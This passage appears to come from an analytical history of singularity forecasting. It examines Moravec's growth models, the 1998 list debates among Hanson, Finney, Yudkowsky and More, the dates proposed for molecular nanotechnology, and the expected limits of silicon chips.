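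The other equation gives d*W*/d*t*, the rate at which knowledge grows, which depends on who does the research. If a constant number of people work at a steady pace without help, d*W*/d*t* = 1, so *W* = *t* and *V* = exp(*t*), which is an ordinary Moore's law.

If computers do all the research, and do it at a rate proportional to their speed, d*W*/d*t* = *V* = exp(*W*). Collecting the terms in *W* on one side gives exp(−*W*) d*W* = d*t*. Integrating both sides gives exp(−*W*) = *c* − *t*, where *c* is a constant that depends on the starting conditions, and therefore

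*V* = 1/(*c* − *t*)

This is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at *t* = *c*. Moravec set *c* to zero and counted time up from negative values, so his version is *V* = −1/*t*. Computer power doubles each time the remaining time halves, as in Yudkowsky's series.

Moravec thought the most realistic case was a mixed one, in which people keep working at a steady pace and computers gradually overtake them, so d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*. The solution is *V* = 1/(exp(*c* − *t*) − 1). Long before *c* it is almost the same as Moore's law, and close to *c* it behaves like 1/(*c* − *t*). Computers contribute as much as people when *V* = 1, which in this model happens exactly one ordinary doubling time before the singularity at *t* = *c*. With a doubling time of two years, computing power would become infinite two years after computers reached half of the research effort.

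Moravec considered *V* = exp(*W*) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through more knowledge may take more computation. He therefore tried weaker relations:

- With *V* = exp(√*W*), or even the exponential of the fourth root of *W*, computer power still becomes infinite at a finite time.
- With *V* = *W*, growth is only exponential.
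- With *V* = *W*², the solution is *W* = tan(*t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = π/2. This would apply if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

Moravec concluded that the singularity first appears somewhere between *V* = *W* and *V* = *W*², a region he found hard to analyse. But for simple powers, *V* = *W*ᵖ, any *p* greater than 1 leads to infinity, although the wait can be long. When computers do all the research and *W* starts at 1, the wait is 1/(*p* − 1) units of time, or one unit for *p* = 2 and ten for *p* = 1.1.

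He did not weaken the assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computer speed, and Hanson's objection about difficulty applies to it. If the work needed for each new unit of knowledge rises as exp(*W*), it grows as fast as computer power, so d*W*/d*t* falls back to 1 and the result is Moore's law again. Hanson thought something like this was already happening. In his comment for the 1998 discussion, he wrote that computers had for decades made engineers much "smarter" without accelerating Moore's law, because their design tasks had become harder. He also noted that schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and that average IQ scores had risen at a steady rate over the century.

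In an intermediate case, research output grows with the logarithm of computer power. Since log *V* = *W*, this gives d*W*/d*t* = *W*, and computer power grows as the exponential of an exponential. Progress keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. Chess may be an example of such diminishing returns. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy showed that the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing capacity grew exponentially. But playing chess is not research, and the result depends on the scale. Every 100 rating points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so when ratings rise in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially.

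### Hanson and Finney on economic growth

Hanson also tested the idea against history. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as processors get faster. On 7 September 1998 he told the list that this conflicted with the historical record, if progress means growth in world output. From a hundred thousand years ago until a century ago, he argued, growth had sped up greatly even though the only processors, human brains, ran at the same speed throughout. Since then computers had become vastly faster, but growth had hardly sped up.

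Finney replied the same day that many things affect growth, so powerful computers could still make a difference. On the second point, he suggested that computers might not contribute much until their total power passed some threshold, which the world's computers had not yet reached. He proposed comparing the total power of all computers with that of all human brains. If Moore's law continued and the economy kept growing, computers would make up most of the combined total within a few decades, and could later exceed the power of human brains by factors of thousands, millions and then billions. If their problem-solving methods were as good as people's, they might increase the world's ability to solve problems by similar factors.

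Finney also doubted that economic growth was the right measure. Laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could adopt them, with some people pushing ahead while others held back.

Hanson was willing to accept total computing power as a basis for the argument. But he replied that continued growth at its present rate would give a doubling time of about two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He also said that there had always been far more unused ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the speed at which society could absorb change had long limited growth.

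Moravec's mixed equation supports Finney's point about the threshold. When computers contribute a thousandth as much as people, knowledge grows only 0.1% faster than it would without them. The model and an ordinary Moore's law therefore predict nearly the same history until the last few doublings, so a century of steady growth can neither confirm nor rule out a later runaway.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) left open the possibility of explosive growth. He argued that the world economy has a slow and a fast mode of growth, and that historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about 150 years. A new technology might bring the switch forward, but only by greatly raising the rate of return on investment.

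### The concession of September 1998

Later in the discussion of Vinge, on 18 September, Hanson turned to Yudkowsky's essay, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He asked whose thinking was supposed to determine the doubling time. If all of humanity's thinking counted, hardware should have improved as the population grew, but for most of history it didn't improve at all. The population had also tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. If only hardware researchers' thinking counted, he saw no sign that doubling times had shortened in proportion to their numbers, although he had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. He also did not expect that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

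Damien Sullivan, another list member, disagreed with Yudkowsky that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced the existing trend. Engineers already used chips to lay out and simulate the next generation of chips, so the feedback had been at work for years and produced exponential growth. Sullivan saw no reason why the next step should be explosive. He also thought comparing all computing with all human thought was misleading, because people use most of their brainpower for things like seeing, speaking and handling office politics, and very little for designing chips.

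Yudkowsky replied the same afternoon that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument. The scenario, he wrote, "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no justification for assuming that the 18-month doubling would continue forever, or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as human researchers. He still considered the scenario pessimistic, because it left out improvements in the quality of thought, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He also maintained that once technology can raise intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made.

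He had expressed similar doubts from the start. In the letter of November 1996 he called his own arguments "totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't keep doubling until it outweighs the world, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. A few days later Yudkowsky described the doubling argument to the list as an "attention-catcher". Sullivan warned him that the most useful readers were also the most likely to notice the weak extrapolation, and would then distrust the rest.

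Hanson did not accept the scenario even as a lower bound on future growth. He told Yudkowsky that it might be far too optimistic in other respects, and that someone would have to answer those criticisms first. The objection is sound, because leaving out some sources of faster progress doesn't make up for an unsupported assumption about the main one. Yudkowsky declined to provide equations, and said that a graph built from past trends would be "a statistical lie". His confidence came instead from his belief that, with hardware equal to the brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman AI running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

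### Max More's doubt and Yudkowsky's answer

The halving series describes only gains in the speed of minds. Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but in his comment for the 1998 discussion he questioned whether much greater intelligence would follow quickly. He argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have to wait for experimental results and cooperate with slower people, and that its imagination would be as limited as before. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to make anyone smarter. He also thought one fast AI would not have much of an advantage over a community of researchers who divided the work. Large improvements in intelligence, he thought, might take years, decades or even centuries, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

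Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human level, because it would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, who could wonder where to put his queen and have a million moves examined in a fraction of a second. An AI could also have a module for perceiving program code as directly as people perceive shapes. That would make it a better programmer than the people who built it, and programming is the skill it would need to improve itself.

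Yudkowsky described the process for what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a human and improves its own design. As the program becomes more intelligent, it can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still on the same hardware. The improvement sustains itself if each gain leads to another at least as large. If each gain is only half the size of the one before, the gains add up to just twice the first and the program stalls. Yudkowsky guessed that the last stall would come below human level, when the program could speed up its existing parts but did not yet understand its own architecture. An earlier program, EURISKO, was a precedent because it improved its own methods but could not program itself to work in new domains.

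Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, and any mind might get stuck at that level. But he argued that humans are poor evidence for this, because genes direct the wiring of their brains and a cognitive scientist can't rewrite the result. This weakens More's comparison with human scientists, but it doesn't show that a program able to rewrite itself would keep improving. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might stay at human level through two or three more doublings of hardware, for ten years at most.

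Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much additional intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He noted that very little had been done to treat this question formally. Even high returns would not remove the physical delays on More's list, such as waiting for experiments. In 1998 Yudkowsky had expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to get around these delays by developing nanotechnology.

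## What molecular nanotechnology promised for computers, and when it was expected

Yudkowsky imagined a superhuman AI developing nanotechnology. Others in his circle thought that human engineers might develop it first, and that it would then supply the computers. Assemblers could make hardware very cheap by copying themselves, and they could use parts of molecular size to build smaller computers that needed less power. Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, distinguished these two benefits. He argued that the first assembler could start a geometric progression, and that the resulting assemblers could build computing capacity "nearly instantaneously". He thought they would probably also build computers with molecular parts, but that a Singularity didn't require this.

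### Cheap hardware from self-copying machines

In *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (MIT Technology Review, 1997), Merkle argued that an assembler able to copy itself would keep down the cost of both the assembler and its products. He compared it to a potato, which contains intricate molecular machinery but costs less than a dollar a pound because potatoes can make more potatoes from soil, water, air and sunlight. Once the assembler's developers had recovered their costs, which might be very high, the main expenses would be raw materials and energy.

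How fast assemblers could multiply depends on the mass of each one and the time it takes to make a copy. Merkle estimated the mass in an earlier article about repairing frozen brains, *The Molecular Repair of the Brain* (1994). Six robot arms, each 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres thick, would weigh less than 10⁸ atomic mass units (a carbon atom weighs 12). A simple computer to control them would weigh about 2 × 10⁸ units, and a memory tape at most another 10⁸. With tools, power and communications, the total should be below 10⁹ units, or a thousandth of the mass of a common bacterium. The foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* likewise describes assembly machines "much smaller even than living cells".

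Merkle assumed a copying time of about a day in his 1997 article. He also assumed that each copy would take a few hundred million operations, and concluded that each operation would have to take a fraction of a millisecond.

An assembler of 10⁹ units has a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, so a kilogram of assemblers contains about 6 × 10¹⁷ of them. If one assembler and its descendants double in number every day, the number of days *n* needed to reach a kilogram is

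*n* = log₂(6 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 59

After 30 days, the assemblers would together weigh only about two millionths of a gram. They would reach a kilogram a month later and a tonne ten days after that. If a kilogram of assemblers could build computers as fast as it had copied itself, it would produce a kilogram of computers a day.

By the same arithmetic, the assemblers would outweigh the Earth after 142 days. The doubling would stop before then because the assemblers would run short of raw material or energy, or would overheat. But they would need to double for only about two months to become useful.

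The schedule depends much more on the copying time than on the assembler's mass. If an assembler weighed ten times as much as Merkle estimated, reaching a kilogram would take about three days less, provided each copy still took a day. But ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, take tens of milliseconds to add a single amino acid. An assembler that needed 30 milliseconds for each of 300 million operations would take more than three months to copy itself, and 59 doublings would take about 17 years.

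### The mechanical nanocomputer

Proponents expected molecular nanotechnology to improve computer performance because transistors become faster and use less power as they shrink. Keyes (1992), in *The Future of Solid-State Electronics*, attributed these gains to lower capacitance and shorter distances between components. Assemblers would shrink components further, to the size of molecules. Merkle mentioned designs for logic elements with fewer than 1,000 atoms. Theis noted in *Nanotechnology and the Information Age* that the smallest logic devices being manufactured in 2001 contained billions of atoms.

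Drexler described a mechanical molecular computer in detail in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, and Freitas (1999) summarized the design in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. Rods about 1 nanometre wide carry knobs and cross each other at right angles. The position of one rod determines whether its knob blocks the other rod or lets it slide. The rods' positions represent 0s and 1s, so each crossing can act as a logic gate. Engineers can build any logic function by combining enough gates of one suitable kind.

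Drexler's benchmark computer has a million gates and 10,000 registers, which are small memory cells. It fits in a cube 400 nanometres across, performs about 10⁹ operations per second and uses about 60 nanowatts (billionths of a watt).

The power figure is low because the gates recover most of the energy that moves the rods. Each gate loses about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, so a million gates running at a billion cycles a second produce 13 nanowatts of heat. Erasing a bit releases much more heat. The thermodynamic minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If the computer erased one bit in every register in every cycle, this would add at least 29 nanowatts. The gates and registers would then account for 42 of the 60 nanowatts.

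Freitas put a typical desktop computer of 1998 at 10⁸ ops, so one nanocomputer would be only about ten times as fast. Ordinary chips, doubling in speed every 18 months, would make up that difference in five years. The nanocomputer's main advantage would be its size and power consumption. Keyes reported that the smallest features on chips halved in size every five years. At that rate, the 5-micrometre lines on Moore's 1975 chip would have shrunk to about 200 nanometres by 1998, and Drexler's entire computer would be as wide as two such lines.

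The table compares a desktop chip with one nanocomputer and with a single layer of nanocomputers covering a square centimetre. The chip's power is approximate. Keyes gave 30 watts for a one-square-centimetre chip in a large computer of 1992.

| | Desktop chip, late 1990s | One nanocomputer | One layer, 1 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Power | about 30 watts | 60 nanowatts | 38 watts |
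| Operations per joule | about 3 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

The layer would produce about as much heat as the chip while doing six billion times as much computing. Its computing power would be six times Bostrom's estimate for the human brain. But the layer consists of about 600 million separate computers, so it would help only with work that can be divided among them. Simulating a brain may be such work, since neurons operate in parallel. A program that has to run one step at a time would run only ten times as fast as on the chip.

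Heat also limits the number of layers. A sugar cube packed with Drexler's computers would perform about 10²² operations a second and produce nearly a megawatt of heat. Merkle's figure for a computer of that size was only 10¹⁸ instructions a second, which would take about 60 watts at Drexler's efficiency. Better cooling would allow more layers. Keyes mentioned an experiment that removed 1,000 watts from each square centimetre of a silicon chip, which would be enough to cool about 27 layers.

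Merkle also expected a sugar cube to hold more than 10²⁰ bytes of data. At his rough figure of 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, that is about 125 atoms per bit. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested the same allowance in 1959, a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms, and called it conservative.

Some of these figures are better supported than others. Drexler calculated the computer's size, speed and power from the known physics of small, stiff parts, but nobody had built the machine. Merkle's estimate of an assembler's mass mixes calculation with guesses. He calculated a maximum mass for the arms, but quadrupled the volume of each logic gate to leave room for power and connections, and assumed that 10,000 gates would be enough to control the assembler.

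Other molecular computers may be faster than this. According to Freitas, electronic devices of the same size might switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, because electrons are much lighter than atomic nuclei. Drexler could give definite numbers for a mechanical computer because mechanical designs were easier to understand and model, though it would probably not be the best design.

A few experiments had produced mechanical parts of roughly the right size. In 1996 researchers at IBM in Zurich used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to slide ball-shaped carbon molecules along a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. That year another group made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across and moved it back and forth with a similar instrument. These experiments showed that very small parts could store information mechanically, but not how to make a million of them and fit them together.

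### Dates from the shrinking of components

When asked how long molecular manufacturing would take, Merkle said he didn't know, but he offered the history of computing as a guide. For 50 years, from relays to integrated circuits, logic elements had become steadily smaller, cheaper and better. Chipmakers were using lithography, which draws patterns on silicon with light, and Merkle expected them to need a replacement "in a decade or so". He concluded that hardware could keep improving at this pace only if somebody developed molecular manufacturing by about 2010 or 2020.

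This projection gives the date by which chipmakers would need a new method, but it doesn't show that they would have one by then. Merkle warned that the schedule could slip. He disliked the suggestion that nanotechnology would arrive at a fixed time whatever people did, and argued that the date depended heavily on how systematically they worked on it. Elsewhere in the article he wrote that the ability to make such products was probably "a few decades away".

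The materials-science graph that Yudkowsky mentioned in his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* gave a later date, 2040, for reaching the level of single atoms. He dismissed that date with "yeah, right!" and asked whether readers had seen the news lately, so he evidently expected that to happen sooner. He did not explain how the graph was made.

A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. Moore's lines of 1975 were 20,000 atoms wide. Narrowing them to one atom takes 14.3 halvings, and at Keyes's rate of one halving every five years, lines would reach that width around 2046. They would reach 1 nanometre, the width of Drexler's rods, around 2036.

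Kurzweil assumed faster shrinking. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he told a congressional hearing that electronic and mechanical technologies were both shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade, or halving every four years. He expected most technology to be "nanotechnology" by the 2020s. At his rate, Moore's lines would reach 1 nanometre around 2024 and the width of a single atom around 2032.

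| Basis | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1997 | Hardware progress needs molecular manufacturing | 2010 or 2020 |
| Graph mentioned by Yudkowsky | Materials science reaches single atoms | 2040 |
| Keyes's rate, extended | Lines 1 nanometre wide | about 2036 |
| Keyes's rate, extended | Lines one atom wide | about 2046 |
| Kurzweil's rate, extended | Lines 1 nanometre wide | about 2024 |
| Kurzweil's rate, extended | Lines one atom wide | about 2032 |

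None of these calculations gives a date for the assembler. Chipmakers could draw a line 1 nanometre wide without being able to put each atom where they wanted it, and a machine that could place each atom might still be unable to copy itself. Merkle made much the same distinction when he compared lithography to building a car by throwing tools at it from more than a mile away. The trend in feature size can't be used to predict how long it would take to invent positional control, even if smaller features bring the two technologies closer in scale.

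The method also depends on the same trend in miniaturization that assemblers were supposed to overturn. Molecular parts by themselves would put computers ahead of that trend only if they came early or turned out much better than the trend required. But assemblers that arrived exactly on the trend's date could still cause a jump in the quantity of hardware, because factories could then copy themselves cheaply, an effect that a graph of shrinking components doesn't include.

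### Dates from judgement

Some people judged the date from the state of the designs instead. Mitchell Porter, who had studied Drexler's *Nanosystems* on a bus trip to the nanotechnology company Zyvex in Dallas, thought in October 1997 that assemblers were extremely close. In *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Porter (1997) wrote that it should be "incredibly easy" to design a complete assembler from the components in the book. Merkle had also proposed a set of molecular tools for making rigid structures from carbon and hydrogen, and Zyvex had just started laboratory work. Porter could imagine somebody building an assembler by 2005 or even 2000.

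He expected computers with Drexler's sliding rods to match what Moore's law would provide in the late 2010s, so assemblers would make dates based on Moore's law obsolete. The nanocomputers' lead over ordinary chips depends on the measure. If ordinary chips doubled in performance every 18 months from 1998, they would match the speed of one nanocomputer in 2003 but not the computing done by the one-centimetre layer until about 2047.

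Porter acknowledged that he meant designs at the level of components, not designs specifying every atom. Even a complete and correct design can be a poor guide to when anyone will build the machine. Charles Babbage designed his mechanical calculator, the Difference Engine, in 1821 and demonstrated a working section in 1832. The design was sound, but as Freitas notes, historians didn't complete a full working machine until 1991.

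Laboratories were also far from being able to build an assembler. The robot arm was still being designed in 1993, when Platt's Wired article *Nanotech* described Merkle and Drexler working on one of about four million atoms. Merkle (1997) wrote that an assembler would contain hundreds of millions or billions of atoms, all in the right places, so it could make at most about one error in a billion operations. Chemists considered a reaction very good if it converted 99% of the ingredients into the desired product. Ribosomes make about one error in 10,000, and at that rate, 300 million operations would leave 30,000 errors in each copy. Scanning probe microscopes could position single atoms, but took hours to arrange a few of them.

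Merkle proposed approaching the problem in stages. Engineers could start with larger building blocks of tens to thousands of atoms, which would take fewer steps to assemble and would tolerate more errors. If the blocks didn't react with the surrounding liquid, the first machines wouldn't need a vacuum. These crude machines would then build better ones. The plan makes each step easier but adds more steps, and Merkle didn't estimate how long any of them would take.

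Drexler knew the designs better than anyone, but Hanson complained that he wouldn't argue about dates. In his message conceding defeat over the 1998 discussion, Hanson compared Vinge to Drexler. He said Drexler had written extensively about nanotechnology and had privately expressed dramatic opinions about how soon it would come and how fast things would change afterwards. But as far as Hanson knew, Drexler had never defended those opinions in public, so others couldn't check whether his reasons were good.

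In a critical account of the field, MIT Technology Review reported that Drexler had declined repeated requests for an interview, while colleagues including Merkle defended the assembler. In his 1994 article, Merkle had called the time needed to develop nanotechnology unclear, and explained that it hardly mattered for his purposes because frozen patients could wait for centuries. The timing mattered more to people trying to date the Singularity.

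### The dispute with Smalley

All these dates depend on an assembler being possible, which some chemists doubted. David Jones, a columnist for the journal *Nature*, objected that individual atoms are so mobile and reactive that they would combine at once with air, water, each other or the assembler. Merkle replied that the assembler would work in a vacuum or an unreactive gas, and would hold its reactive parts in position so that they touched only what they were supposed to.

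Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and the leading scientific spokesman for the US government's nanotechnology programme, made two more specific objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. The first became known as the "fat fingers" problem. A chemical reaction involves several atoms close together, and Smalley argued that a machine would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for them all. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, that an atom might bond to the finger holding it so that it could not be released.

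Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. He pointed to ribosomes as proof that molecular machines can build this way. The argument continued in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, and Drexler's *Engines of Creation 2* includes material from that exchange. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. Drexler responded that assemblers would position molecules mechanically instead of relying on their random motion in a liquid, so they needn't have biology's limits.

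Merkle proposed tools that might avoid the fingers problem in particular reactions. One tool ends in a pair of carbon atoms that binds hydrogen very strongly. An arm would hold this tool over a diamond surface and pull off a single hydrogen atom, while the diamond held its other atoms in place. Quantum-chemical calculations suggested that this step had little or no energy barrier. A different tool would put a hydrogen atom back, carrying it on a tin atom. Because tin binds hydrogen weakly, the hydrogen would move to the surface instead of sticking to the tool.

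This is a reasonable answer to Smalley for a few reactions on a stiff surface. It is much weaker support for the claim in Merkle's 1994 article that people could build almost any structure they could specify, provided it obeyed the laws of physics and chemistry. Calculations for single reactions also don't show that a machine could perform hundreds of millions of them without a serious error.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about the dangers of nanotechnology in Wired in April 2000. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, suggested that Smalley feared such warnings would threaten government funding. That fear might explain why he spoke out, but it has no bearing on the chemistry. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who pioneered molecular self-assembly, told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as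 scientists learned more about making very small structures.

Better computers would not require an assembler that could build almost anything. Merkle limited his tools to carbon and hydrogen, which he thought would be enough for struts, bearings, gears and robot arms. Porter believed that pure diamond would be enough for the whole range of nanomechanical devices. If they were right, an assembler restricted to carbon and hydrogen could build Drexler's mechanical computer.

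## The argument that nanotechnology would make the Moore's law dates obsolete

Extending the Moore's law trend makes no allowance for the sudden arrival of a machine like Drexler's, so Yudkowsky thought the resulting dates were too late. He had called his own date of about 2035 "a very pessimistic projection" in the passage that Hanson criticized in September 1998. Replying to Hanson, he said one reason was that the projection left out nanotechnology. He expected "several sharp spikes" in progress, enough to "disrupt the world in which Moore's Law is grounded".

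Nobody in the debate set out the nanotechnology part of this claim step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. Moore's law describes chips made by printing patterns on silicon, so it gives no information about whatever replaces them.
2. Computers built by assemblers would be far ahead of the trend, not one more doubling along it.
3. Assemblers would arrive before the crossing date.
4. More computing power would bring greater-than-human intelligence sooner.

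If any of these is false, a date from Moore's law could still be wrong, but not for this reason.

### The limits of silicon

Engineers in 1997 already expected transistors to stop shrinking. In *Keynote Transcript*, a speech to an Intel developers' conference on 30 September, Moore (1997) predicted about five more generations of chip technology. Each generation narrowed the smallest features to about 70% of their previous width and took about three years, so five would last until about 2012. Moore also cited a colleague's estimate that the industry would "run out of gas" in 2017.

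One obstacle was the insulating layer in the newest transistors, which was already only about ten molecules thick. Another was power, which rises with a processor's clock speed, area, capacitance per unit area and the square of its voltage. Moore considered a processor two generations ahead, with five times the clock speed, twice the area and four times the capacitance per unit area. At the same voltage, it would use 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 times the power, or 400 watts instead of 10. To stay at 10 watts, engineers would have to cut the voltage by a factor of √40, from 3.3 volts to about half a volt.

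Five days after the speech, Finney gave the Extropians list a similar reason for expecting computer technology to hit "a big wall" within ten years. The electric field in a transistor is the voltage divided by the distance across it, so the field grows as transistors shrink unless the voltage also falls. Finney thought the chemistry of silicon set a minimum voltage. He expected computer performance to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential for a while and then levels off, as the speed of sewing machines had. He thought it might level off a few orders of magnitude above its 1997 level, and he saw no practical replacement for silicon.

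Another list member, Curt Adams, saw no particular reason why the technology that replaced chips would improve in the same way, a point on which the nanotechnology argument depends. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 6 October, Adams recalled Moore telling Wired that the law would probably hold for another 10 to 12 years. After that, the industry would need something radically different, and Adams added that it might not exist by then.

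Eugene Leitl, also on the list, had been more pessimistic in November 1996. He denied that computer power was still doubling every two years, and complained that processors were hardly getting faster at exchanging data with memory. He expected computer power to jump when machines with very many processors became common, then stall at the limits of lithography until nanotechnology arrived.

The table lists these limits together with Bostrom's and Kurzweil's.

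| Forecaster | What ends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1997 | Room for improvement in existing silicon technology | about 2007 |
| Finney, 1997 | Rapid growth in computer performance | by 2007 |
| Moore, as Adams recalled | Moore's law | 2007–2009 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | The usefulness of Moore's law for prediction | about 2012 |
| Moore, 1997 | Five more generations of chips | about 2012 (calculated) |
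| Moore's colleague, 1997 | The shrinking of transistors | 2017 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Moore's law | by 2019 |

How much these limits matter depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. With Moravec's 10¹⁴ ops, the supercomputer in Bostrom's forecast matches the brain between 2004 and early 2007, before any of these limits is likely to stop it. With 10¹⁷ ops and a doubling time of 18 months, it does so in 2022, after all of them, so the last years of the forecast depend on a technology that nobody in 1997 could identify.

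Kurzweil agreed that silicon chips would reach a limit but expected computing power to keep growing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, which used, in succession, electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. On his account, each technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over as the old one levels off. Growth sped up through these changes. The speed that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms.

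Bostrom had also pointed out that the trend had survived such changes. He listed ways to extend it, including X-rays or electron beams to draw finer patterns, more layers, larger chips that could tolerate defects, and materials such as gallium arsenide. On the Extropians list, Gregory Sullivan shared an interview in which Moore discussed some of the same methods. Moore called the step from five layers of wiring to six a "piece of cake", because manufacturers had learned to polish each layer flat before adding the next. However, a chip still had only one layer of transistors.

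Past predictions of limits had also been unreliable. In his speech, Moore recalled calculating that an insulating layer could never be thinner than about 1,000 angstroms (100 nanometres), but by 1997 the thinnest were about 30 angstroms. Early in his career he had also "proved" that nobody should make silicon wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch. By the time of the speech, the industry used eight-inch wafers.

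Four changes of technology are a small sample, though, and Kurzweil chose which machines to plot. In his 1997 interview with Scientific American, Moore said the trend was regular because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, and spent whatever that took. He put the industry's research budget at $20 billion to $30 billion a year. The same motive would lead companies to pay for a successor to silicon, but the successor might not be ready in time, and an outsider with a much better technology could still overtake them all.

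The premise about silicon is therefore reasonable for the later crossing dates, but it doesn't support earlier ones. If nobody knows what will replace silicon, the replacement could be late or disappointing. Leitl's forecast included a wait of unknown length.

### A leap or another doubling

In his reply to Adams, Yudkowsky agreed that the next technology need not follow the old curve. He expected nanotechnology to bring "a huge leap, followed by a few more huge leaps", ending at about a quadrillion times the speed of existing computers. He said he didn't care what sort of curve this followed, because it would provide far more computing power than a Singularity required.

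A quadrillionfold (10¹⁵) increase is about 50 doublings, which would take 75 years at 18 months each. Yudkowsky didn't explain the figure, and a single desktop machine built to Drexler's mechanical design would not reach it. By the numbers in *Nanosystems*, a computer 10¹⁵ times as powerful as a 1998 desktop would use about 6 megawatts.

Earlier the same day, Finney had answered a list of technologies that Yudkowsky thought would get computers past the limits of silicon circuits. Finney set aside diamond disk drives, parallel processing and networks because they had nothing to do with those limits. He thought copper wiring would probably help only modestly, and that quantum computers, quantum transistors, scanning tunnelling microscopes and nanotechnology were unlikely to yield components of commercial quality, at a commercial price, within ten years. If the industry did leave silicon by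 then, he expected it to choose gallium arsenide, which engineers had already used in working circuits. He doubted that computing power per dollar would double even five times by 2007.

In his speech, Moore gave examples of the gap between a laboratory device and a product. Intel could make samples with lines 0.15 micrometres wide, but nobody had tools to do this over a large area or in production. Customers had also been slow to accept the integrated circuit. In the early 1960s Fairchild offered an aerospace company a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, on a single chip. The company used 16 kinds of flip-flop, had an expert on each, and found dozens of ways Fairchild's was worse. According to Moore, Fairchild overcame this resistance when his colleague Robert Noyce offered complete circuits for less than customers paid for the separate parts.

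The invention behind Moore's law therefore began as a worse but cheaper product. This may also be why Kurzweil's curve is smooth. If buyers adopt a new technology as soon as it is slightly cheaper or better than the old one, the technology enters the market near the existing trend and improves mostly afterwards.

Assemblers might be an exception because they could copy themselves. If one assembler could become a kilogram of assemblers in two months, the delay between a laboratory device and cheap mass production might be short. Finney's objection would then apply to the first assembler but much less to the computers that its copies built. The objection also covered only the ten years to 2007, which leaves 15 years for a leap before 2022.

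Such a leap requires the first assemblers to be reliable, copy themselves cheaply and build good computers. Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt this in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a web document that he revised in 2000. He suggested that nanocomputers might be one of the first products of nanotechnology, or even a prerequisite for the assembler. If they were a prerequisite, somebody would have to build the first ones without assemblers, presumably in a laboratory and at high cost. He also wrote that he could find no explanation of the stages nanotechnology would go through or of what it could do at each one. If its abilities arrived in stages, as in Merkle's plan, early nanocomputers might continue the Moore's law trend rather than leap ahead of it.

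Kurzweil's forecast shows that very powerful molecular circuits don't by themselves imply a leap ahead of the trend. He wrote that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as a human brain, or 2 × 10²² calculations per second by his estimate of the brain's capacity. By his formula, $1,000 buys that much computing in about 2040, so the circuit would be a leap only if it sold for about that price many years earlier.

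Yudkowsky admitted in September 1998 that he had only a good amateur's knowledge of nanotechnology. He relied on Drexler for the claim that very fast computers were possible, and programming them seemed to him more likely to succeed than nanotechnology. He knew of nobody who understood all the fields well enough to project the whole curve. Experts in each field seemed confident that their own part would succeed, but this is weak evidence for a forecast that needs every part to work.

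### Assemblers and the crossing date

Bostrom's figures show how much the forecast depends on when assemblers arrive. With his estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain and a doubling time of 18 months, the best computer would match the brain at about the start of 2022. If assemblers made the best computer a million times as powerful overnight, the gain would equal 19.9 doublings, or about 30 years of growth at that rate.

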